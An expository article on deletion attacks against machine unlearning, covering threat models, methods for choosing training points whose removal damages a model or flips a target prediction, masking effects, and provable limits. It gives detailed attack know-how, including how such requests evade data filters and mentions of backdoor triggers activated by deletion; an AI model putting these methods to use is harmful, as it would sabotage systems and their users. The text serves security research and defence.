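# Deletion requests chosen to harm a machine-learning model

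## Background: deletion requests, unlearning and the attacker's position

A deletion attack is an attempt to damage a machine-learning model by asking its owner to delete some of its training data. The data are real and unaltered, and the harm comes from the choice of what to remove. The attack is possible because of machine unlearning, which updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular data. Researchers developed unlearning largely to serve legal rights to erasure, and they often test methods on randomly chosen data points. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) argue that real requests will not be random, since they will depend on what people want, whom they know and what the data contain. Deletion attacks are the extreme case of non-random requests, because the person making them wants the model to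 fail.

### Training, and why one point is hard to take back

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples. In the simplest case, each of the n training points is an input with its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". Training a neural network starts from random parameters. The algorithm takes a small batch of points, computes a loss (a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the labels) and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this with further batches, usually going through the whole training set several times. The owner then measures accuracy on test points that were not used in training.

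Deleting a photograph from the training database does not change a model already trained on it, and no part of the model corresponds to that photograph alone. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain how training makes the photograph's influence hard to remove. Each update starts from parameters that all the earlier updates have shaped, so a photograph in the third batch has some indirect effect on every later update. The order of the batches is also random, and two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. For deep networks, there is no formula that is quick to compute and gives the effect of one training point on the final model.

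The straightforward remedy is full retraining, in which the owner drops the forget set (the points whose removal someone has requested) and trains again from scratch on the remaining data. This can take a lot of computing time. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors to train GPT-3, a language model that is now old and small. Retraining is much slower than approximate methods even on small benchmarks. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports 701 seconds for retraining, 60 seconds for the approximate method it proposes and 7.8 seconds for the fastest alternative. Other jobs were running on the same processor, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

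### Exact unlearning by sharding

Exact unlearning promises the result of retraining without necessarily doing all the work. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the training set, F for the forget set and R for the update procedure. The update is exact if

$$R(D, A(D), F) =_d A(D \setminus F),$$

where $=_d$ means "has the same distribution as". The definition compares distributions because training is random: even two honest retraining runs would not agree parameter by parameter.

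The best-known method of this kind is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The owner splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. To classify a new input, the system takes a majority vote of the models' predictions. Each training point affects only one model, so when a deletion request arrives, the owner retrains only the model whose shard held the point. To shorten retraining further, the owner adds each shard's data to training one slice at a time and saves the model's parameters before adding each slice. Retraining can then restart from the last state saved before the deleted point was added.

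Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each and measured a 4.63-fold speed-up over full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and a 2.45-fold speed-up for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Results were worse on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36-fold, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) dropped by 19.45 points because each model was trained on one shard, which has too few examples of each class. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. Sharding stops saving time once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

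SISA's guarantee holds if people choose their deletions without regard to the models that the owner has published. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that it can fail otherwise, and built request sequences that made it fail on three image datasets. SISA splits the data randomly into shards before the requests arrive. A requester can learn something about that split from the published models, and using this information to choose deletions makes the deleted set correlated with the split. The updated system then no longer follows the distribution that a fresh retraining would give. An attacker who studies the model before choosing points is in this position, even if all the requests go out in a single batch. Retraining from scratch with fresh randomness avoids the problem.

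### Approximate unlearning

Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves the owner with more models to train and store. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites this trade-off as the reason for turning to approximate unlearning, which keeps the trained model and adjusts its parameters directly. Some methods estimate the deleted points' influence on the parameters and remove it in a single step; *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) does this for linear models. Others reverse the usual training update for a few steps to raise the loss on the points to be forgotten. Gradient-based updates are now the dominant approach, according to *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026).

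How close to retraining does such an update come? One formal standard, which Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, set beside the exact one, requires that for every set E of possible models

$$P(R(D, A(D), F) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D \setminus F) \in E) + \delta.$$

When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning, and larger values permit a looser match. Many practical methods for deep networks have no such bound. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that most of the theory covers convex training objectives and low-dimensional settings, and that the accuracy of most unlearning methods is poorly understood. This makes the evidence on deletion attacks harder to interpret, because when a model gets worse after an approximate update, the cause may be the loss of the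 data or errors in the update.

For the largest models, approximate unlearning is close to the only option. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and notes that an owner cannot shard the training data once the model is trained. Cianfarani and Cohen consider current unlearning methods not yet suitable for large-scale deployment, so most of the evidence on attacks below comes from experiments and proofs on models far smaller than commercial ones.

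### What the attacker can do

In a deletion attack, the attacker acts after training has finished and only submits deletion requests, without altering the training inputs, their labels or the inputs the model later classifies. Zhao and colleagues state these limits explicitly, as do Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, where the attacker poses as an ordinary data provider citing privacy. Each request must name a real training point that the attacker owns or controls.

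Two quantities bound the attack. One is the request budget, the number k of points that the attacker can have deleted, or its share k/n of the training set. The other is the pool C of points from which the attacker may choose. If g measures whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the error rate, the task is to find

$$\max_{F \subseteq C,\; |F| \le k} \; g(R(D, A(D), F)) - g(A(D)).$$

Published attacks often assume that the attacker can choose from a large pool of training points. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker choose from the entire training set but caps the number of deletions at the square root of its size, so at most 100 points out of 10,000, or 1 percent. A single user of a large service would own only a handful of points, and probably not the most damaging ones. A wider pool is more plausible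 for an organised group. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their novels from a language model. They call such requesters collective because the group can act on knowledge of the full training set, not only of its own data.

Barash and colleagues leave the points out before training instead of deleting them afterwards. This makes no difference for exact unlearning, because the updated model has by definition the same distribution as one trained without the points. Experiments that omit points are therefore direct evidence about deletion attacks on an owner who retrains.

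Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, including its parameters, and can calculate or simulate what a deletion would do. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work from the model's outputs or from a substitute model trained for the purpose. Zhao and colleagues' black-box attacker has no prior knowledge of the trained model, while the one in Barash and colleagues' experiments may know its general type, so black-box success rates from different papers do not measure quite the same thing. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, treat knowledge of the training set separately, which seems right because a contributor may know much of the data and nothing about the parameters. They also point out, as most studies do not, that a real service would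 receive the attacker's requests mixed with those of ordinary users, which might increase or reduce the damage.

### What the attacker may want

Jasiorski and colleagues study the crudest aim, which is to lower the model's overall accuracy. Barash and colleagues study a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants a single chosen test input to receive the wrong label while accuracy on other inputs stays within a small tolerance. Other attacks fall between these two and target a class (all photographs of dogs, say) or a subpopulation, meaning a group of inputs with similar features, such as dogs photographed at night. A subpopulation need not match any legally protected group. Small subpopulations are attractive targets because a modest number of deletions may remove every training point that represents them.

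Qian and colleagues' attacker tries to widen a fairness gap, the difference in how a model treats two groups of people, again without lowering accuracy enough for the owner to notice. Other attackers may target robustness, the model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone slightly alters the input. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack whose requests are chosen to distort how certain the model is of its answers, which can leave every predicted label unchanged.

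### Attacks that look similar

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs. Its model was trained on 50,000 pictures from its members, and one member contributed 60 of them, all sharp, correctly labelled pictures of a poisonous species. In a deletion attack, this member asks the app to delete those 60 pictures, 0.12 percent of the training set, hoping that the updated model will classify the species as edible.

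The same member could have planted data before training. In *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uploads doctored pictures that push the model towards the error, together with camouflage pictures that cancel their effect. The model works normally until the camouflage is deleted at the attacker's request. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a variant in which the deletion activates a hidden trigger. In both attacks, the damage comes from the planted data that remain after the deletion.

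The member might instead use a request as cover for altering a picture. Hu and colleagues consider a server that keeps no copy of the training data and so relies on the user to upload the data to be forgotten. A user who blends material from another class into the upload can make the model forget more than the user ever contributed. In Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack, the attacker turns a "delete" instruction into a "modify" instruction and leaves a subtly changed point in the training set. Of their attacks, only the static one, in the form that removes whole points, is a deletion attack in the sense used here.

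Finally, the member could demand the removal of pictures that the app never trained on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, optimised such pictures against approximate unlearning methods and drove accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph set, down to 3.6 percent, below the 10 percent that guessing would give. This result is little evidence about deletion attacks, because it depends on the owner computing the update from whatever file the requester sends. An owner who looked up the record in order to retrain without it would find nothing to remove. By contrast, retraining does not stop a deletion attack, because the harm comes from the absence of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that accuracy can fall even under full retraining if the deleted points are prototypical.

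### Why data filters find nothing

Defences against data poisoning usually look for anomalous points, such as a picture with the wrong label or an image whose internal representation in the model is far from others of its class. A deletion attack involves no such points, because the 60 mushroom pictures and the pictures that remain after the update are all genuine. Barash and colleagues therefore describe their attack as "immune to defense via data sanitation". *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) provides some experimental support for this. It ran a range of poison detectors on CIFAR-10 samples that were harmless in themselves but especially informative for the model, and every passive detector in the comparison missed them.

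Checking the requests does not help much either. An owner can compare each requested point with the training records, which would expose a crude request for data that were never there. Huang and colleagues found forgeries harder to catch when they were near-copies of real training images. None of the six checks they tried filtered these out without also hampering valid requests. A deletion attack passes a comparison with the records because the requested point is in them and the requester is entitled to name it. The owner could also compare the model's overall accuracy before and after the update to catch a heavy general loss, but the attacks of Barash and colleagues and of Qian and colleagues are designed to keep overall accuracy almost unchanged.

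## How the points to delete are chosen

An attacker with a budget of k requests wants the k training points whose removal does the most damage. The damage depends on the model that exists after the deletion, so the attacker has to predict the owner's update for each possible choice of points. Zhao and colleagues therefore write the task as a two-level optimization. Give every training point $z_i$ a variable $\omega_i$, equal to 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 if not. Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on one point; g is again the attacker's measure. Against an owner who retrains, the problem is

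$$\max_{\omega \in \{0,1\}^n} g(\hat\theta(\omega)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \omega_i \le k, \quad \hat\theta(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

At the lower level, the owner finds the parameters that best fit the remaining data. At the upper level, the attacker chooses ω, knowing how the owner will respond. ω is fixed at 0 for points outside the attacker's pool. If the owner uses approximate unlearning, that method's update formula replaces retraining at the lower level. To preserve overall accuracy, the attacker can subtract a multiple of the training loss from g, as Qian and colleagues do in their attack on fairness.

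*Challenging Forgets* (2024) uses the same two levels to search for the forget set of a fixed size that is hardest to unlearn. The search is meant to test unlearning methods, but replacing its upper-level measure with the attacker's g would turn it into an attack.

There are far too many possible forget sets to try them all and pick the most harmful. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every way to remove 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and that 11 points would take about 4.5 years. Barash and colleagues limit their attacker to removing 100 points out of 10,000, which can be done in more than $10^{241}$ ways, and testing each would require training a model. A fast exact method for the general problem is also unlikely. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, note that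 a close variant is NP-hard even for linear regression, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Attackers therefore rely on heuristics. The damage a heuristic achieves is a lower bound on the damage possible with the same number of deletions, because the heuristic may have missed a more harmful set.

### Searching by retraining

Barash and colleagues give three ways to change the label of a single test input. In the mushroom app, for example, the attacker might want the model to label one photograph of a poisonous mushroom "edible".

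The simplest method deletes the target's nearest neighbours. The attacker picks a distance measure, such as Euclidean distance, and computes how far the target is from every training photograph not labelled "edible". The k closest photographs form the forget set. Deleting them removes the nearby examples that support the right answer, so the nearest remaining examples support the wrong one. The attacker needs the training data but usually no model, though Barash and colleagues use a substitute model when the victim is a deep network, presumably because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what the network treats as similar.

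In a greedy search, the attacker leaves out one training point, retrains the model, records the probability the new model assigns to the target's correct label, and puts the point back. After doing this for every point, the attacker deletes the one whose absence lowered the probability most, then repeats the process on the remaining points until k have been deleted. Choosing 100 deletions from 10,000 training points takes about 995,000 training runs. At one minute per run, the search would last almost two years, so it suits only small models that train quickly.

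Genetic search evaluates whole forget sets instead of single points. It begins with two random sets of k points, the parents. Each new set, or offspring, combines k points drawn from both parents, and each point then has a 1/k chance of being replaced by a random training point. The attacker scores a set by the probability that a model trained without it labels the target "edible". The two best sets become the next parents. The number of training runs is roughly the number of generations times the number of offspring per generation, so 50 generations of 20 offspring take about 1,000 runs. Scoring whole sets lets the search find points that do damage only in combination, but those points must first land in the same set by chance.

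### Estimating a deletion without retraining

Influence functions replace most of this retraining with a formula. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$ lists how fast the loss on point i changes as each parameter changes. At the trained parameters θ*, the gradients of all the training points add up to zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the total loss further. Removing point i upsets this balance by $-\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$, and the parameters must move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move is enough. The estimated shift is $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$, and its estimated effect on the attacker's measure is

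$$v_i = \nabla g(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*).$$

To choose a forget set by ranking, the attacker computes a score $v_i$ for every point and deletes the k points with the highest positive scores. The product of $\nabla g$ and $H^{-1}$ is the same for all points, so the attacker can score the whole training set with one trained model and one difficult calculation. The attacker must know the model's parameters, and the derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks break this assumption, so Hu and colleagues average the scores over five networks trained with different random seeds. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters would have $10^{14}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it.

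An adaptive version lies between ranking and full greedy search. The attacker deletes only the top-ranked point, retrains, recomputes all the scores and repeats. Deleting k of n points this way takes about k training runs, instead of the roughly k times n that full greedy search needs.

Owners who unlearn approximately use much the same formulas. Qian and colleagues write out two of them, which for the deletion of whole points become

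$$\theta' = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in F} \nabla\ell(z;\theta^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta' = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla\ell(z;\theta^*).$$

The first-order update on the left takes a step of fixed size τ that raises the loss on the deleted points. The inverse-Hessian update on the right uses the curvature to scale the step. It is the influence estimate summed over the deleted points.

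### Turning yes-or-no choices into numbers

With a formula for the owner's update, an attacker can improve the whole forget set at once by following a gradient. The obstacle is that a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient. Zhao and colleagues let each $\omega_p$ take any value from 0 to 1 and pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that approximates the jump between keeping and deleting:

$$\theta'(\omega) = \theta^* + H^{-1}\sum_p s(\omega_p)\,\nabla\ell(z_p;\theta^*), \qquad s(\omega_p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(2\omega_p-1)}}.$$

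The number φ sets how steep the curve is. At φ = 10, an ω of 0.2 counts as 0.0025 of a deletion, 0.5 as half a deletion, and 0.8 as 0.9975 of a deletion.

The attacker starts with a random ω for each point, computes θ′ and g, and changes every ω slightly in the direction that increases g. After many such steps, the attacker requests the deletion of each point whose ω is at least 0.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could instead choose the k points with the highest ω. Qian and colleagues repeat the procedure from several random starting points because one run may produce a poor set.

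Differentiating the formula shows how this method relates to ranking:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \omega_p} = s'(\omega_p)\,\nabla g(\theta')^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_p;\theta^*).$$

Apart from the factor $s'$, this is the influence score with $\nabla g$ evaluated at the updated parameters, so the attacker rescores the points as the forget set changes. However, H and the gradients of the individual points keep their values from before any deletion. This is correct if the owner applies this inverse-Hessian update. If the owner retrains instead, the attacker is optimizing against an approximation of retraining and may miss the most harmful sets.

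### When the attacker cannot see the model

In the black-box setting, the attacker trains a substitute model, chooses the forget set that damages it most, and sends those deletion requests to the owner of the target model. This works better the more similar the two models' boundaries between classes are. Zhao and colleagues varied the network architecture in one experiment and the unlearning method in another. The requests usually transferred, with attack success rates from 0.68 to 1.00. Barash and colleagues use substitutes in greedy and genetic search, where the attacker can work without the owner's parameters given a learner that reacts to deletions in the same way as the owner's.

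An attacker who does not know the model can train a substitute, but needs enough of the original training data to make the substitute realistic.

| Method | Training runs by the attacker | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | None, or one substitute for a deep network | Training points, labels and target |
| Greedy search with retraining | About k × n | Training data and the learning algorithm, or a substitute |
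| Genetic search | About generations × offspring | Training data and the learning algorithm, or a substitute |
| Influence ranking | None with the owner's parameters, one with a substitute | Parameters and training data |
| Adaptive greedy search | About k | Training data and the learning algorithm, or a substitute |
| Gradient on relaxed choices | None with the owner's parameters, one with a substitute | Parameters, training data and the unlearning method |

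### A worked example: the slope of a line

Every method that scores points one at a time has the same weakness, which is visible in a model with a single parameter. Fit a straight line through the origin, y = bx, by least squares. Its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

Suppose two training points lie at (10, 10) and eight at (1, 0). The least-squares line through the origin has slope Σxy/Σx² = 200/208 = 0.962. If an attacker wants to lower the slope, deleting one of the points at (10, 10) reduces it only slightly, to 100/108 = 0.926, but deleting both reduces it to 0/8 = 0.

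For the influence estimate, reduce the weight of one large point gradually from 1 to 1 − t:

$$b(t) = \frac{200-100t}{208-100t}, \qquad b'(t) = \frac{-800}{(208-100t)^2}.$$

At t = 0 the slope falls at a rate of 800/208² = 0.0185. The influence estimate uses this rate for the whole interval from t = 0 to t = 1, which gives a fall of 0.0185. The exact fall is 0.9615 − 0.9259 = 0.0356, nearly twice the estimate.

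Konrad and Kuschnig prove an identity that shows where the difference comes from. Let $r_i = y_i - bx_i$ be the residual, the vertical gap between a point and the original line. Deleting any set F then lowers the slope by exactly

$$b - b_{-F} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin F} x_i^2}.$$

For one large point, the residual is 0.385 and the numerator is 3.85. Dividing by the remaining 108 gives a fall of 0.0356. The influence estimate divides by the original 208 instead, as though the deleted point still affected the fit. Deleting both points doubles the numerator to 7.69, but the denominator drops to 8, so the fall is 0.962, which is 27 times the fall from deleting one point. By comparison, the two influence estimates add up to 0.037, and the two exact single effects add up to 0.071.

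In the example, the effect of the deletions also depends on the owner's method. Retraining after both deletions gives a slope of 0, but the inverse-Hessian update with the curvature of the full data moves the slope only to 0.925, because that update is the sum of the two influence estimates. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the remaining data instead. This update is exact for least squares, but an attacker using it to choose points would need to invert a new matrix for every candidate set.

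### Masking

Statisticians call this effect masking. Each large point hides the importance of the other, because the line's slope stays near 1 while either one remains. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves that masking can be almost complete. In a regression through the origin, as two points move farther out along a line of slope 1, the sum of their exact single effects tends to zero, while the effect of deleting both tends to the difference between 1 and the slope of the other data. In the example above, moving the pair from (10, 10) to (100, 100) reduces the sum of the single effects to 0.0008, but deleting both still lowers the slope from almost 1 to 0.

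In the ten-point example, ranking underestimates the damage but still selects the right pair, because deleting any of the small points would raise the slope. Adding one point at (1, 5) makes ranking choose badly when the attacker has two deletions. The slope is then 205/209 = 0.981. Deleting the new point alone lowers it by 0.0193, and deleting one large point lowers it by 0.0176. Ranking by exact single effects therefore picks the new point and one large point, which leaves a slope of 0.926, whereas deleting both large points would leave 5/9 = 0.556. Greedy search makes the same mistake even if it computes each step exactly, because it deletes the new point first and has only one deletion left for the two large points.

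Hu and colleagues prove that such failures occur in ordinary linear regression and separate three causes. One is that influence scores ignore leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. The true effect of a single deletion is the influence estimate divided by 1 minus the leverage, so the score is most misleading for extreme points. The large points in the example have a leverage of 100/208 = 0.48. Correcting for leverage makes single effects exact but leaves two problems with groups. In amplification, the group does more than the sum of its members. For c identical points of leverage h, the group's effect is

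$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of one, which grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. In cancellation, two points each move the model the attacker's way when deleted alone, but deleting both achieves less than deleting the better one. Cancellation cannot occur with a slope through the origin, where two deletions that each lower the slope always lower it further together. It needs a model with at least two parameters.

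Huang and colleagues looked for these failures in data that could plausibly arise without an adversary. One of their artificial datasets has 1,000 points that follow a falling trend and ten distant points, 1 percent of the data, that raise the overall slope to 0.52. Removing those ten changes the slope to −0.99. Ranking points by influence and ranking them by the exact effect of deleting each one alone both selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and removing these left the slope positive. In another dataset, a single point lay so far out that the fitted line passed almost through it. Deleting it would have reversed the slope, but influence ranking did not select it because its residual was tiny.

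### How well influence estimates work for groups

Koh and colleagues found better results on real data than these examples suggest. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of mostly similar points, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. The summed influence usually understated the true change but ordered the groups almost correctly, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means identical orderings). Their theory does not guarantee this, and they constructed artificial groups for which the influence estimate had the wrong sign. They also show that the understatement can be large when few remaining points resemble the deleted ones, as happens when an attacker removes most of a small subpopulation.

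The results of later tests on neural networks depend heavily on how the groups were formed. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) removed random groups and found that summed influence ranked them accurately but misjudged the size of their effects. Rescaling the summed estimate made it more accurate. Splitting each group into two clusters and weighting them separately raised $R^2$, the share of variation the estimate explains, further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a small image network. These results are weak evidence about ranking as an attack, because accuracy was measured against a mathematical stand-in for retraining and an attacker would not choose random groups. Their finding that a group's total can hide opposing effects is more useful to an attacker. In one random group of handwritten digits, the two clusters' contributions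 had opposite signs for several digit classes. An attacker who knew this could request deletion of only the cluster whose removal harms the model.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately used groups of very similar points and compared the estimates with real retraining. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation of summed influence ranged from strong to almost zero. They improved it in every case, by up to 0.67, with a term for interactions between points. If δ is the estimated parameter shift from deleting the whole group and $H_g$ the matrix of second derivatives of g, their estimate is

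$$\nabla g(\theta^*)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_g\,\delta.$$

The second term adds up contributions from every pair of points, which are positive when the two deletions push the model in similar directions. If g is the loss on test data, deleting two near-duplicates therefore raises the loss more than their separate estimates suggest, which makes them worth removing together in a deletion attack. Heo and colleagues instead apply their method to choosing data to add, where near-duplicates waste space. When they selected training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, their method averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for plain influence ranking.

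Even this estimate fails for the pair in the slope example. In that example, g is the negative of the slope, so $H_g$ is zero and the new term vanishes. The estimate fails because deleting the data changes H. An older second-order method is meant to account for this change. Hu and colleagues recommend it for clusters of similar points, but in the slope example it raises the estimate for the pair only from 0.037 to 0.073, while the true value is 0.962. Heo and colleagues found the method unstable in their tests.

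An alternative is to learn the interactions from training runs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits a model that predicts performance based on which of 24 groups of training data are present. With 1,024 observations, one version predicted the effect of removing several related groups together more accurately than the nine alternatives. In a smaller test of finding three-way interactions, the same approach did worse than a simpler regression at 48 and 64 observations but much better at 160. An attacker could use such a model to find masked groups, but would first have to divide the data into a few groups and then do many training runs on a substitute.

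### Greedy and exact search

Adaptive greedy search recomputes the scores after each deletion, which removes some of the masking. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair under cancellation in their regression setting if the best single point belongs to that pair. In their experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a two-layer network, it beat one-pass ranking at every budget they tried. However, it has no general guarantee. By a well-known theorem, greedy search achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value if each addition helps less as the set grows. Masking violates this condition, because deleting the second large point in the slope example has far more effect once the first is gone.

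Greedy search succeeded in all of the realistic tests by Huang and colleagues, including the dataset with ten distant points, and failed only on data constructed to defeat it. This favours the attacker, who does not construct the data in a deletion attack. However, Konrad and Kuschnig found a lasting failure in real data from a trial of small loans in Mongolia. One early choice kept greedy search away from the best set, and the gap grew with the number of deletions. In most of their other datasets, greedy search chose different points from the best set but had nearly the same effect. These differences would matter little to an attacker, who cares about the effect.

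For problems like the slope, an exact search is now fast. Konrad and Kuschnig use the fact that the change is a ratio of two sums. They start with a guess η for the largest possible fall in the slope, give each point the score

$$x_i r_i + \eta\,x_i^2,$$

and select the k highest. The fall that this set produces becomes the new η, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. In the eleven-point example with two deletions, η starts at 0 and the method first selects the new point and one large point, like ranking. Their removal lowers the slope by 0.055. With η = 0.055, each large point scores 7.4 and the new point only 4.1, so the method switches to the two large points, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.425. Another round selects the same pair, and the search ends with the best answer.

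The second part of the score overcomes masking because it favors removing points that hold the line in place. The search took less than 200 milliseconds to choose 100,000 deletions from a million points. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge that someone could use such a method to steer a model by having records removed. Their guarantee covers only effects of this ratio form, such as a single regression coefficient. Attacks on neural networks still depend on the heuristics above.

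## Proofs about how far a number of deletions can move a model

The heuristic searches give only lower bounds on the damage. A proof can set an upper limit that holds for every forget set of size k, including masked sets that the searches miss. The limits below all depend on how the owner trains the model, and ordinary deep networks meet none of their conditions.

### Models with a single minimum

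The simplest limit needs two properties of the training loss. The loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters a distance d changes the loss on any one point by at most Ld, so L caps how hard a single point can pull on the model. The loss is M-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature M. Parameters at distance d from the minimum then have an average loss at least (M/2)d² above the lowest possible. Zhao and colleagues state that under these conditions, deleting k of n points moves the minimum by at most

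$$\|\theta^*_D-\theta^*_{D\setminus F}\|_2 \le \frac{2Lk}{Mn}.$$

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proves the case of one deletion, and the same argument works for k. Let θ minimize the loss on the full data, let θ′ minimize the loss on the remaining data, and let d be the distance between them. On the full data, the average loss is at least (M/2)d² higher at θ′ than at θ. The loss on the remaining data is no higher at θ′ than at θ, so the k deleted points must account for the whole increase. Each of them adds at most Ld to the total loss, or Ld/n to the average. Therefore (M/2)d² ≤ kLd/n, and dividing by d gives the limit d ≤ 2kL/(Mn).

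With L = 1, M = 0.1, n = 10,000 and k = 100, the parameters move by at most 2 × 100 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.2. This also limits changes to individual predictions in a linear classifier, which predicts one label for positive scores and the other for negative scores. If every input has length at most 1, no score changes by more than 0.2. An input with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps its label whichever 100 points the attacker picks, but an input with a score of 0.1 might not.

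The limit can be far above the real effect because it combines the largest gradient of any point, L, with the smallest curvature of any point, M. In the ten-point slope example, with squared error as the loss and slopes between 0 and 1, the two distant points give L = 200 and the eight small ones give M = 2. The limit for two deletions is then 40, but deleting the worst pair lowers the slope by only 0.96.

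Many standard losses, including that of logistic regression, are convex but not strongly convex. The owner can make them strongly convex by adding a regulariser, a penalty of (M/2)‖θ‖² that pulls the parameters towards zero. Neel and colleagues point out that a stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to its data but also moves it away from the best fit. Owners who care about accuracy will want a small M, but with M = 0.001 the limit in the worked example would be 20 instead of 0.2, too large to rule out much.

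The theorem compares exact minima, but an owner who unlearns approximately stops short of the new minimum. Neel and colleagues show that this gap can be kept small. Their method starts from the old parameters, takes a few gradient steps on the remaining data after each deletion, and adds random noise before publishing the model. If the curvature in the worked example is at most 1, 20 steps per deletion bring the parameters within 0.0001 of the new minimum before the noise is added. This holds for long sequences of requests, even adversarial ones, as long as at least half the data remains.

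The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their training loss has many minima and no positive M. Two very different sets of parameters can fit the data almost equally well, so a small change in the loss no longer implies a small change in the parameters. Removing a few points could lead training to a different minimum. The theorem does apply if the owner trains only a regularised final layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed, provided that nobody can demand the deletion of data used to train the fixed part.

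### Models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one training point by adding random noise during or after training. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one point and any set E of possible models,

$$P(A(D)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(A(D')\in E).$$

The formula resembles the standard for approximate unlearning, but it compares training on two different datasets, while the standard compares an update with retraining.

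Each deletion can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so k deletions can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a property called group privacy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this property to an attacker who can alter, add or delete up to k points and who knows everything except the noise. If the attacker's measure g is never negative, its expected value can grow by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

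Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on all the data has a 1 percent chance of mislabelling the target. Ten deletions can raise this chance to at most 2.7 percent, and 24 deletions to at most 11 percent. From 47 deletions on, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so it no longer limits the chance. With ε = 1, the limit allows a tenfold increase after only three deletions. The formula does not include the size of the training set, so the limit for 24 deletions is the same with ten thousand training points as with ten million, although an owner with more data can usually tolerate a smaller ε.

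A weaker and more common form of differential privacy adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. With δ = 0.00001, the limit for 24 deletions rises only from 11.0 to 11.1 percent. But under the strict form, no number of deletions can make a possible outcome impossible. Ma and colleagues note that the weaker form allows an attacker to reduce the objective they study to zero with finitely many changes.

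Neither form needs convexity, so both cover deep networks if the owner trains them privately. Against a deletion attack, the guarantee also requires the owner to retrain with fresh noise, because the attacker has usually seen the original model, which carries information about the noise used to train it.

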